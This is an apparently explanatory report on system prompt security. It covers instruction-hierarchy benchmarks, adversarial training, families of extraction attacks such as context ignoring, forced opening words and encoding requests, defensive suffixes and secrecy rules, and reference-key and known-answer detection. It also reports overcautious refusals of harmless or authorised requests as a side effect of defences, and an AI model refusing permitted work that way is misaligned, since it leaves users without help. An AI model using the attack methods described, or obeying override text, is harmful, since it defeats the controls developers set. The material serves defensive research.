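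Some apparent overrides are just failures to follow the system message. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system message of an adventure game, then sent messages that should trigger the rules but didn't contradict them or attack the model. All five models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number grew, which is a reason for developers to keep the list short. The real system messages the researchers collected contained 5.1 such rules on average.

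Mu and colleagues also found that o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was much better than GPT-4o at finding the relevant rule in a long context, but improved less on tests where it had to resolve a conflict. DeepSeek R1 did poorly on many of the tests. Its published input format puts the system message before the conversation without a marker, so Mu and colleagues infer that following system messages wasn't a priority for its developer.

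Models from 2025 and 2026 do considerably better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer. They ran 499 scenarios, five times each, in which the user asks for something the system message forbids. On average, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time, and they passed 96.6% of control scenarios, which had no conflict. The table gives pass rates for some of the models. "Topic and stance" covers rules about which subjects the assistant may discuss and the attitude it may take towards them. The last three columns test the same rules, each worded three ways, against direct requests to break them.

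| Model | All rules | Topic and stance | Plain wording | Firmer wording | Firmer wording with a scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 97.7 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 99.1 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 89.0 | 73.8 | 96.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 70.1 | 88.6 | 41.1 |
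| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 72.6 | 33.1 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 93.8 | 78.3 | 93.2 | 85.0 |

The Xbox system message limits the assistant to permitted topics, which is the kind of rule models follow best. Scenarios with this kind of rule had an average pass rate of 97.1%. But models obeyed the system message only 53.2% of the time when it forbade every tool call and the user asked for one. A developer who wants an assistant to use no tools is better off not connecting any.

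Firmer wording, which added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised the average by 14.9 points. Models that had done badly with plain wording gained the most, while GPT 5.4 had almost no room to improve. The drop in the last column is partly due to scoring, because the model also had to give the prescribed refusal to pass. DeepSeek scored 41.1%, but it didn't necessarily break the original rule in the other 58.9% of cases.

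McCauley and colleagues gave each model a single user message that asked for the forbidden thing directly or indirectly, much as a customer might ask the kiosk for a recipe. They didn't test several turns of pressure, so the high scores are little evidence of how well the models resist gradual persuasion.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Wallace and colleagues trained on attacks prepared in advance, whereas Guo and colleagues had an attacker model write new ones throughout training. They began with simple high-priority instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret or using only ASCII characters, and paired each with a short program that checks whether a reply obeys. The attacker model, which has no safety training, writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the assistant, uses the program to check the reply, and revises the message. When the attacker's budget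 runs out, the assistant answers the final message several times, and training reinforces the replies that pass. As the assistant improves, the attacks that still work become harder.

An assistant could pass many of these tests by refusing whenever anyone mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as failure. A model trained without these tasks had an average helpfulness score of 61.3% on safety conversations, compared with 77.3% for one trained on the full set.

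The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On conversations OpenAI had collected from people attacking its earlier models, in which developer and user instructions conflicted, the score rose from 83% to 95%. The model got slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%.

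Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, offering a bounty for success and letting them refine their attempts. The attackers broke 36.2% of the tasks they tried on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). Success per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. These tasks came from the same collection as the training data, so an unusual rule in a real system message might be easier to break. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the finished assistant, its success rate started low and rose during training.

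The training data may also leave out some kinds of conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, which specify what to accomplish, from constraints, which restrict how to accomplish it. They found that Guo and colleagues' dataset and a similar one from NVIDIA contain no conflicts between two goals. A user who tells an Xbox support agent that it is now a marketing writer comes close to creating such a conflict, since the user is replacing the whole task.

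To fill the gap, they built 9,544 examples from pairs of text-processing instructions. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply is the user's sentence, unchanged, inside XML tags. These examples teach the model to treat lower-ranked text as input to process, even when it contains an instruction.

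Chen and colleagues measure the result with a ratio:

conflict resistance = score with a conflict / score on the same task without one

A model that scores 80 without a conflict and 60 with one has a conflict resistance of 75%. Training on the new examples raised average conflict resistance across four benchmarks by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. The benchmark tasks looked nothing like the training examples. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In a few cases conflict resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as a sign of excessive defence and suggest adding examples without conflicts to the training data. They did not test the models against attackers who adapt to the new training, so they don't know whether the gains would persist against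 such attacks.

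## How system messages are extracted and whether they can be kept secret

A model can repeat its system message because that message is ordinary text in its context. If a user asks for the text at the start of the conversation, the model can copy it the same way it would copy a line from an error log the user had pasted. The input format gives developers no way to supply text that the model can follow but can't quote.

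Whether a model refuses a request to reveal its system message depends on its training and on what the developer wrote. Jawad and Brunel (2025) write in *PSM* that, to the model, an extraction request is "merely another instruction to be followed". A rule against disclosure therefore conflicts with the user's request, and models resolve such conflicts imperfectly.

Sometimes an attacker can get a system message without persuading the model to reveal it. Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface, lets an administrator set a system message for each model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the program sent those messages to the browser of every ordinary user who logged in, a leak that no wording in the system message could have prevented.

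### Five families of extraction attack

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested detectors against five families of attack and their combinations:

- A direct request asks for the system message outright, or asks questions about its text.
- Context ignoring adds an instruction to disregard earlier text, including any rule about secrecy.
- Context manipulation puts filler between the system message and the request, because models tend to give more weight to recent text.
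- Forced opening words make the model begin its reply by agreeing.
- Obfuscated spelling replaces letters with similar-looking symbols, so that the request looks less like those the model learned to refuse.

Forcing the assistant to begin its reply with a promise to help works because each new token depends on the ones before it, and a refusal is unlikely to follow such a promise.

Gakh and Bahsi attacked an assistant of their own that lists and reads documents. Its system message described what it could do and contained no instruction to keep the message secret. They wrote prompts, tried them on the assistant, and discarded any that failed or worked unreliably. They then combined families, testing again after each addition. This gave them 11 classes of 1,000 prompts, five using a single family and six using a combination. They added 1,000 harmless prompts to measure false alarms.

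They ran three open-source detectors on this collection. LLM Guard uses a classifier, a model trained to label a prompt as an attack or harmless. Vigil combines a classifier with fixed rules, a search for similar known attacks, and a canary word. Rebuff uses simple heuristics, a similarity search, a canary word, and a second language model that judges the prompt. The canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff were ineffective as supplied.

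The collection is suitable for measuring a detector's recall, because every prompt in it extracted a system message. It can't show which family of prompts succeeds most often, because the researchers kept only successful prompts, and the same number from each family. The prompts succeeded against an assistant with no secrecy rule, so some might fail against an assistant that has one.

Gakh and Bahsi also compare the detectors by F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that concern real attacks:

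F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Attacks outnumber harmless prompts by eleven to one in their data. On that data, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have 99.5% precision and an F1 score of 0.95. The hypothetical detector in the earlier Xbox example had the same recall and false positive rate, but only 27% of its alarms were real, for an F1 score of 0.41. A developer choosing a detector should therefore look at recall and the false positive rate, which don't depend on how common attacks are.

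### How researchers decide that a message has leaked

The strictest measure is an exact match, which counts an extraction as successful only if the reply contains the system message word for word. A single changed comma makes it a failure. Most studies therefore use a measure of text overlap. Jawad and Brunel use ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the original:

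ROUGE-L recall = length of longest common subsequence / length of system message

The restriction in the Xbox system message, "do not provide answers that are not related to Xbox", has ten words. The reply "Provide answers that are not related to Xbox" scores 0.8 because it contains eight of those words in order, even though it reverses the rule. The reply "I can only help with Xbox questions" reveals the rule but scores 0.1.

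Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. The original prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version telling the agent to refuse each of these steps scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a faithful rewrite in a different format scored 27. Even on BERTScore, which compares words by meaning rather than spelling, the reversed version scored 96.7 and the faithful rewrite 86.5.

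Measures of meaning compare whole texts, either by converting each to a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are, or by asking a judge model whether the texts mean the same thing. Li and colleagues add a keyword score, the share of the system message's important terms, such as tool names and restrictions, that the attacker recovered. They also measure function by running an assistant on the extracted text and comparing its answers with the original assistant's. Function matters most to someone who wants to copy the product, because two assistants can behave the same way even if their system messages have no sentences in common.

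Whether a system message appears to have leaked can depend on the measure used. When Jawad and Brunel sent polite requests to an undefended GPT-5-mini, no extractions succeeded as measured by text overlap, but a judge model found the message's meaning in 54% of replies. GPT-5-mini was apparently paraphrasing its instructions, so a developer who checked only for copied text would have missed the leaks.

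Extracted text can also be inaccurate despite a high score. In one example from Li and colleagues, the attack recovered every keyword in the system message of a warehouse stock assistant, but the extracted text also listed duties that the real message never mentions, such as managing supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. The keyword score doesn't penalise these inventions. Researchers can spot them by checking the original, but an attacker doesn't have it, which is why it mattered that two students independently extracted the same text from Bing Chat.

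### Telling the assistant not to disclose its instructions

The easiest protection to add is a sentence in the system message that forbids disclosure. Li and colleagues tested one on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against six attacks that were not designed to overcome it. The sentence reduced the keyword score of the strongest attack, which was their own, from 49.9 to 14.6, and that of a direct request from 13.4 to 2.7. Two other attacks also recovered fewer keywords.

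The remaining two attacks did not weaken. Their keyword scores started low and rose slightly, from 1.1 to 1.8 and from 5.4 to 7.4. In both, the attacker infers the system message from what the assistant says about itself in reply to innocent questions. A rule against revealing instructions gives the assistant little reason to refuse such questions, and a support agent is of little use if it won't explain what it can help with.

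The strongest attack still recovered much of the message's meaning. The similarity in meaning between the recovered text and the original fell only from 81.4 to 72.6, which was still higher than any of the other five attacks achieved without the defence. The defensive sentence seems to have protected the message's details better than its general meaning. Li and colleagues measured only what attackers recovered in this test, so it doesn't show how the sentence affects ordinary answers.

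### Searching for a better protective suffix

Jawad and Brunel looked for more effective wording by automated search. Their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), adds a short suffix to the end of the system message and needs only ordinary access to the model. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes five candidate suffixes.
2. The software tries each candidate against 50 extraction prompts and a set of ordinary questions.
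3. It shows the language model the ten best suffixes so far, with their scores, and asks for five better ones.
4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, or stops when a suffix is good enough.

The score combines leakage with a penalty for worse answers. If rₐ is the ROUGE-L recall for attack a, and U is the usefulness of the assistant's answers compared with those it gave before, then

L = (1/10) × ln( Σₐ exp(10 × rₐ) )

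score = L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U)

The search looks for the suffix with the lowest leakage score, L. The exponential makes L depend mostly on the attack that extracts the most, so a suffix that stops 49 attacks but fails completely against one still gets a poor score of about 1. A suffix that stops all 50 scores about 0.39 rather than 0, because the formula adds up a term for each attack. Jawad and Brunel give 0.65 as an example of a score low enough to stop the search. At that score, one attack could still recover almost two thirds of the message's words.

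They then tested the finished suffixes on three lists of attacks that the search had not used. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a judge model found the meaning of the system message in the reply. The test used 30 system messages of the kind businesses write. The plain instruction is one sentence forbidding the model to reveal or describe its system message.

| Attacks | Model | No defence | Plain instruction | PSM suffix |
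|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite requests | GPT-5-mini | 54 | 40 | 13 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 78 | 47 | 4 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| Commands to override | GPT-5-mini | 42 | 31 | 8 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 34 | 18 | 2 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 14 | 6 |
| Mixed techniques | GPT-5-mini | 42 | 28 | 8 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 59 | 51 | 5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 11 | 4 |

The plain instruction helped in every row, and the suffix helped much more. The newest of the three models, GPT-5-mini, still leaked the most with the suffix.

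These are averages over attempts, and an attacker needs only one success. The 13% in the first row represents about 86 leaks in 660 attempts, from 22 requests sent to each of 30 assistants. Those leaks could all come from four weak system messages, or all 30 could have leaked at least once. The search is meant to limit the worst attack, but the results don't show how many messages withstood all 22 requests. Jawad and Brunel also set the temperature to zero, so their results don't show what an attacker could gain by repeating a request at a setting like the kiosk's 0.7.

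The suffix had little measurable effect on ordinary answers. Jawad and Brunel measured usefulness by comparing answers, with and without the suffix, to reference answers written by GPT-4o. With the suffix, usefulness was between 99.7% and 101.9% of the original level for the business messages, and reached 114.8% on one model for a second set of more general instructions. A figure above 100% means only that the answers moved closer to GPT-4o's. The average could also hide needless refusals of a few unusual questions, such as a customer asking what rules the assistant has to follow about refunds. Such refusals are worth testing for separately, because OpenAI's early hierarchy training made a model refuse harmless questions about its system message more often.

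Jawad and Brunel compared PSM with a filter that runs outside the model and blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the system message. On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter cut successful extractions by the mixed techniques from 59% to 3%, slightly better than PSM's suffix. When the same attacks asked for the answer in another language, the filter cut the rate only from 59% to 48%, compared with 6% for the suffix, because a translation shares few words with the original.

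Such a filter can also block honest replies. If the Xbox assistant declined the request for a pasta recipe by saying it can't "provide answers that are not related to Xbox", it would repeat more than five consecutive words of its system message, so the customer would see nothing.

Both defences were tested against fixed lists of attacks. Jawad and Brunel acknowledge that the suffix may not work against attack families missing from the search, and they leave multi-turn attacks to future work.

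### Requests to convert the message into another format

Some attackers ask the assistant to convert its system message into another form instead of asking for it directly. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, argue that models often treat such a request as a harmless formatting task and fail to recognize that complying discloses the message. Unlike Gakh and Bahsi's obfuscated prompts, the request is in plain English, but the reply is in an unusual form, so a filter that searches the reply for the original wording may miss the leak.

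Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system messages containing sensitive details, such as access keys and internal policies. They kept 46 that the models consistently refused to reveal when asked directly, then asked for them in various encodings and file formats. A judge model counted any disclosure as a leak, even a fragment or a paraphrase, which is a looser standard than Jawad and Brunel's.

In the defence tested, a reasoning model rewrote each system message once, before deployment. The rewritten messages forbid full or partial disclosure, tell the assistant to refuse requests that would expose protected text indirectly, and give these rules priority over user requests. The table shows the percentage of system messages that leaked before and after rewriting, for a common configuration-file format and for text with letters replaced by symbols.

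| Model | File format, before | File format, after | Replaced letters, before | Replaced letters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96 | 63 | 35 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 61 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89 | 54 | 61 | 65 |
| Mistral Small | 66 | 24 | 72 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77 | 50 | 57 | 0 |
| Granite 4.0 | 50 | 29 | 50 | 3 |

All seven models had refused to disclose these messages when asked directly, so a developer who tried only that would have been falsely reassured. Rewriting greatly reduced leaks on Gemini, but slightly increased the share of messages that leaked on LLaMA with replaced letters. The rates for the bottom three models are consistent with totals of 29, 30 and 34 messages rather than 46, so those rates are less certain.

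An attacker can also try one format after another. For structured formats as a group, Sahu and colleagues report that the leak rate fell from 98% to 67% for GPT-4.1-mini, from 74% to 11% for Gemini, and from 96% to 76% for LLaMA. They call these figures averages, but each is higher than the rate for any single structured format in their detailed results. The figures are probably the share of messages that leaked in at least one format, which is more relevant to a persistent attacker.

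Sahu and colleagues didn't test whether the rewritten messages changed ordinary answers. There is some reason to expect that they did, because the sample rewrite begins by telling the model that it is "a security-focused language model". That role is less suited to helping a customer with a broken controller than the role of an Xbox support agent.

### Is a system message worth keeping secret?

Li and colleagues call the system message critical intellectual property, and Jawad and Brunel compare it to a secret recipe that sets a product apart from the general model it runs on. People buy and sell good prompts on online marketplaces. A competitor who extracts a system message can give it to the same commercially available model and get a similar assistant without paying for the months of testing behind it. The harm depends on the product. A writing assistant may consist of little more than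 its system message, while a shop's assistant also relies on stock data and customer accounts that the competitor doesn't have.

Secrecy may also make later attacks harder. Li and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o print a set phrase against its instructions. They succeeded 13.3% of the time without any extracted text and 76.7% of the time with text from their own extraction attack. However, they also changed the wording of the attack between the two conditions, and text from an extraction method with an average keyword score of just 0.3 still raised the rate to 40.7%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the new wording, or from the presence of any plausible text.

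OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, takes the opposite position. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system message as a secret or use it as a security control. According to the entry, the real risk comes from what the developer put in the message, or from giving the model jobs that other software should do, rather than from the leak itself. Attackers can also work out many of an assistant's rules by using it, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' test, where a secrecy instruction didn't weaken two of the attacks.

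In one of OWASP's examples, the system message of a bank's chatbot includes the daily transfer limit for customers, $5,000. If the payment system enforces the limit, an attacker who reads the message learns little that a customer couldn't find out by trying to transfer $6,000. If only the chatbot enforces it, an override attack could get past the limit even if the message stays secret.

The current edition, OWASP (2026), which appeared in August, renames the entry "Hidden Context Exposure". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains that the entry now covers any hidden operational context. SecureFlag, a security training company, says this includes retrieved documents and descriptions of the assistant's tools, and advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it. The wider scope makes sense, since a model can quote a retrieved document or a tool description as easily as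 a system message.

The two positions are largely compatible. OWASP's argument is about security, and it leaves open the possibility that a competitor might profit from a well-written system message. A developer with valuable wording can add a protective suffix, which takes little effort once the search is finished, and accept that a determined attacker may still get the text. Accepting that risk makes no sense for a password, because one leak is enough to let an attacker in.

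The following should therefore never go in a system message:

- passwords, API keys (codes that let a program use another service) and user tokens
- database connection strings, and details of internal systems that would help an intruder
- the application's user roles and permission structure
- any limit or access rule that no other software enforces

OWASP recommends keeping sensitive data in systems that the model can't access directly and having ordinary software check permissions. If the Xbox assistant needs to look up an order, for example, the shop's server should hold the key to the order database, confirm that the customer owns the order, and send the model only the delivery date.

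By this standard, the Xbox system message is harmless, since it contains only a role, a tone and a restriction to one topic. Adding a reference key changes that, because the key has to be in the system message and attackers who extract the key can defeat the check.

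## Reference keys

The reference key rests on a prediction. Chan and colleagues expect that an attack which makes the assistant abandon its system message will also make it lose any information stored there. A developer can't easily measure whether an assistant still follows its instructions, but can easily check whether it still returns a known string. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developer chooses a random string k, the key, and adds it to the system message.
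2. The assistant talks to users as usual.
3. At some point, the developer's staff or software asks the assistant for its key. Call this question the probe, q.
4. The staff or software compares the reply r with k.
5. If r doesn't contain k, they raise an alarm. Otherwise the conversation continues.

With sₖ for the system message including the key, and the rest of the notation as before,

r ~ p( · | sₖ, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ, aₜ, q )

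alarm if r does not contain k

Chan and colleagues only outline this procedure. They don't specify who asks, how often, how to compare the strings, or what to do after an alarm.

### The kiosk test

Chan and colleagues added a 12-digit number to the Xbox assistant's system message. The assistant gave the number correctly when asked, but couldn't when they asked again after using the DAN role-play prompt. They report that the check succeeded in all five attempts.

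Catching five out of five attacks is weak evidence of high recall. A check that catches only 55% of attacks would catch five in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. They also tried only role-play attacks on the key, and report no results for instructions to ignore earlier text or for gradual persuasion. The false positive rate is unknown because they don't say how often the assistant fails to give its key in ordinary conversations.

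### What a missing key shows

The key was still in the context when the assistant failed to repeat it. Chan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that manipulation makes the assistant "forget its key", but the jailbreak had only made the right answer unlikely. Perhaps the model answered as DAN, a character with no reason to know an Xbox kiosk's key. If so, the check works on this attack because the attack replaces the assistant's whole identity, and it may not work on attacks that change less.

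Whether the assistant is on task and whether it repeats its key are separate questions, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Repeats the key | Does not repeat the key |
|---|---|---|
| Still on task | **Correct pass.** The assistant explains how to pair a controller and gives the key when asked. | **False alarm.** The assistant explains how to pair a controller, but treats the probe as an attempt to extract its instructions and declines. |
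| Has left its task | **Missed attack.** A visitor has talked the assistant into writing pasta recipes, and it still gives the key when asked. | **Correct alarm.** The assistant is playing DAN and can't give the key. |

The kiosk test produced one correct pass and one correct alarm. The value of the check depends on how often it gives wrong passes and false alarms.

Reference keys are likely to miss any attack that changes the assistant's behaviour but leaves the rest of the system message intact. Nothing prompts the assistant to leave out its key when a visitor moves in small steps from cooking games to recipes, or gets it to recommend a fraudulent repair shop.

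A model can disobey its system message and still quote it accurately. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system message of 363 models, with an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the code out of each model. It succeeded with 296 of them, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were among the 50 that didn't reveal the code, and the remaining 17 were unsuitable for the test. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply contained the exact code, so all 296 models broke one part of the system message while reproducing another part perfectly. Each of those replies would have passed a reference-key check. However, the agent was trying to get the code itself, so the figure doesn't show how often a recipe attack would go unnoticed.

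False alarms have at least two causes, one of which is an instruction to keep the system message secret. Bing Chat's system message, for example, told the assistant to refuse requests for its rules. An assistant with both that instruction and a reference key could fail the probe by following the instruction.

The other cause is that assistants drift from their instructions in long conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system message. At each round, they asked one copy a set question to test how well it still followed its message. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo lost about 10% of its score over the conversation, and LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions less well. The tests covered five kinds of instruction, only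 one of which was remembering stated facts, so the average doesn't measure how often a model would lose a key. Newer models may drift less.

LLaMA also gradually took on the other chatbot's instructions, although neither chatbot was trying to attack. An alarm would be useful in such a case because the assistant has left its task, but the developer wouldn't find an attacker.

### An attacker who learns the key first

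Chan and colleagues concede that the check fails if the attacker asks for the key before the jailbreak. The attacker can then include the key in the new instructions. When probed, the manipulated assistant returns the right string, and the check passes even if that string came from the attacker's text instead of the system message.

Getting the key takes little skill, because the assistant in the kiosk test gave it to anyone who asked. If the developer uses the same key on every kiosk and never changes it, one curious visitor can defeat the check at every branch. The developer may also be worse off than with no check, since they would see a log full of correct keys and think nothing was wrong.

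The obvious response is to tell the assistant to keep the key secret, but then it also has to recognise the developer's probe. If staff type the probe into the chat, the model receives it as a user message, just as it would from a visitor. The formula for r has no term for who typed q. For the same words at the same point in the conversation, therefore,

probability that the assistant passes the probe = probability that it gives a visitor the key

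If a healthy assistant passes the probe 95% of the time, a visitor who asks in the same words will get the key 95% of the time. A secrecy rule that makes the assistant reveal the key to such visitors less often also makes it fail the probe more often, which causes more false alarms.

The developer can try to avoid this by keeping the words of the probe secret, so that the assistant gives its key only to someone who supplies a password. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. They wrote 500 scenarios in which the system message contained a password and confidential information, and sent each model one request with the password and one without it. They then repeated the requests inside a fixed jailbreak template. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model handled correctly.

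| Model | No password: leaked nothing | Password: gave the information | No password, jailbreak: leaked nothing | Password, jailbreak: gave the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 83.4 | 100.0 | 37.8 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 95.4 | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 94.8 | 40.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8 | 88.0 | 11.8 | 85.0 |

GPT-4o never leaked, but it failed 16.6% of the requests it should have granted. A reference-key check with that false positive rate would be nearly useless. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 20 of them attacks, it would raise about 163 false alarms, so even if it caught every attack, only 11% of its alarms would be real. The jailbreak template made GPT-4o refuse most authorised requests and made Gemini 2.5 Flash leak on most unauthorised ones. On a kiosk, such a refusal could cause an alarm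 after a failed attack, and such a leak would give the attacker the key. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already did much better than the others under pressure. Even so, Sam and colleagues recommend checking passwords outside the model, and perhaps giving models no confidential information at all.

The assistant also can't verify who someone is by questioning them. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five assistants that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. When asked to devise a test, Claude refused, and ChatGPT set questions but said that the answers couldn't prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded the answers, which came from public information and engineering knowledge, and accepted the user as a developer. Qwen and Mistral said that this status gave the user no extra access,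 so an assistant that is fooled about identity won't necessarily reveal a key. But Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity has to come from outside the conversation.

### Possible repairs (reasoning, not tested results)

Chan and colleagues tested no way of repairing the check, so the case for each of these changes rests on reasoning alone.

The simplest option is a fresh key for each session. The software generates a random string when a conversation begins and inserts it into the system message, so a key from an earlier session no longer works, even if someone posted it online. A visitor can still ask for the key and use it within the same session, which is the attack that Chan and colleagues describe. On a busy kiosk, a session may last all day, so a leaked key could keep working until the day ends.

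A larger improvement is to probe a copy of the conversation. The software copies the transcript, adds the probe to the end, reads the reply and discards the copy, so the user sees neither the probe nor the reply. This also keeps replies containing the key out of the live chat, where a manipulated assistant could repeat one to pass the next probe.

Li, Liu and colleagues measured drift in a similar way. They took a finished conversation, replaced one user message with a test question, and had the model answer from that point. To detect an attack, the software should instead add the test question after the user's latest message, because replacing that message could remove the attack.

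Probing a copy hides the developer's question, but the live assistant still has the key and can reveal it. The software can avoid this by leaving the key out of the live conversation. It makes the copy, generates a new key, adds it to the copy's system message, and immediately asks for it. Users can't extract the key beforehand because it doesn't exist until the software has made the copy. If an attacker has planted an old or invented key in the conversation, a manipulated assistant may return that one, and the software will flag the mismatch. This method also largely removes the secrecy conflict, because no user will ever see the key, so the copy's system message can tell the assistant to repeat it on request.

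This version is close to known-answer detection, which also asks a model to repeat a secret string, but in a separate check on untrusted text. It still misses an assistant that writes recipes but remembers its key. An attacker who expects the check could also pass it without knowing the key, by letting the assistant answer questions about keys.

If the developer prefers to keep the key in the live system message, the software could send the probe as a system or developer message, a role that ordinary users can't write in. The assistant could then be told to reveal the key only to that role. This would let the model distinguish the probe from a user's request, but the rule works only as well as the model has been trained to rank instructions. A model that follows such rules reliably should also resist most override attacks, so it would have less need for the check.

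Whatever the probe looks like, ordinary code should compare the strings, because a second model could make a mistake or follow an instruction that the attacker had planted in the reply. The code should look for the key anywhere in the reply, since requiring an exact match would reject "My reference key is" followed by the right digits. *DataSentinel* (2025) uses this rule for known-answer detection. The code might also remove spaces and hyphens first, in case the model groups the digits like a phone number. Even with these allowances, a reply is unlikely to pass by chance, because a random guess at 12 digits is right once in a trillion tries.

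### Cost and frequency

Each probe takes one extra model call, in which the model has to read the whole conversation to produce a 12-digit reply. After 20 exchanges of 150 tokens each, the input is about 3,000 tokens plus the system message.

Probing after every exchange doubles the number of calls. If the software waits for the result before it shows the assistant's reply, it can withhold a manipulated one, but every customer waits longer. Probing after every fifth exchange adds only 20% to the number of calls, but a manipulated assistant may give up to five replies before the next probe. If an attacker uses only two of them, the next customer may get the other three. If the software can detect that a new customer has arrived, it should start a fresh conversation rather than probe the old one.

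Frequent probes also produce more false alarms. If a healthy assistant fails 1% of probes, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 probes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The software could repeat the probe before it interrupts anyone, which would require one more call after each mismatch. That would remove most random failures, but it wouldn't help if the assistant refuses the probe on principle.

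## Known-answer detection and canary words

Known-answer detection and canary words also depend on a secret string, but they use it differently from a reference key.

| | Known-answer detection | Canary word | Reference key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the string sits | In the instruction for a separate check, just before the untrusted text | In the system message, or in documents the assistant retrieves | In the system message |
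| Which model reads it | A detector, whose replies users never see | The assistant | The assistant |
| What raises the alarm | The string is missing from the detector's reply | The string appears in a reply to the user | The string is missing from the reply to a probe |
| What the alarm suggests | The text contains an instruction | Someone is extracting hidden text | The assistant has left its task |

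A canary word and a reference key can sit in the same place, but the sign of an attack is the canary word appearing in the output or the reference key missing from the answer to a probe. If a developer used one string for both, every correct answer to a probe would look like a leak.

### Known-answer detection

*DataSentinel* traces known-answer detection to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima. The method suits applications that process text written by strangers, such as an assistant that summarises web pages. A page's author may have hidden an instruction for the assistant, so the software first sends the page to a detector model instructed to repeat a random string and ignore everything else. If the detector fails to repeat the string, something in the page probably kept it from following its instructions.

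Write k for the string, s_d for the detector's instruction, x for the untrusted text, g for the detector, and || for joining two texts. The rule is

flag x if k does not appear in g(s_d || x)

In an example from *DataSentinel*, k is DGDSGNH and the clean text is a sentence from a film review. The detector replies "DGDSGNH", so the software accepts the text. In the contaminated version, the same sentence is followed by an instruction to classify a second review as positive or negative. The detector replies "negative", which answers the added instruction but doesn't contain k, so the software flags the text. The added instruction is harmless, but the check detects instructions regardless of their purpose.

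*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tested the method against an attack that combined several techniques. The detector missed none of the attacks when the application's task was to spot duplicate sentences, and between 0% and 11% when it was to identify hate speech, depending on which task the attacker injected.

### Training the detector against an attacker

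*DataSentinel* also proposes an improved detector of the same name. An ordinary model is not trained for this job, and an attacker may write text to evade the check. *DataSentinel* therefore makes the detector more likely to follow injected instructions. When it does, it fails to repeat its string, which reveals the attack.

The training is a game between a simulated attacker and the detector:

1. The attacker has a set of clean texts and an instruction to inject into them. It searches for connecting text that will make the application's model follow the instruction while the detector still repeats k.
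2. The training software adjusts the detector so that it fails to repeat k when it reads these attacks, but still repeats k when it reads clean text.
3. The attacker searches again, this time against the adjusted detector. Three rounds were enough.

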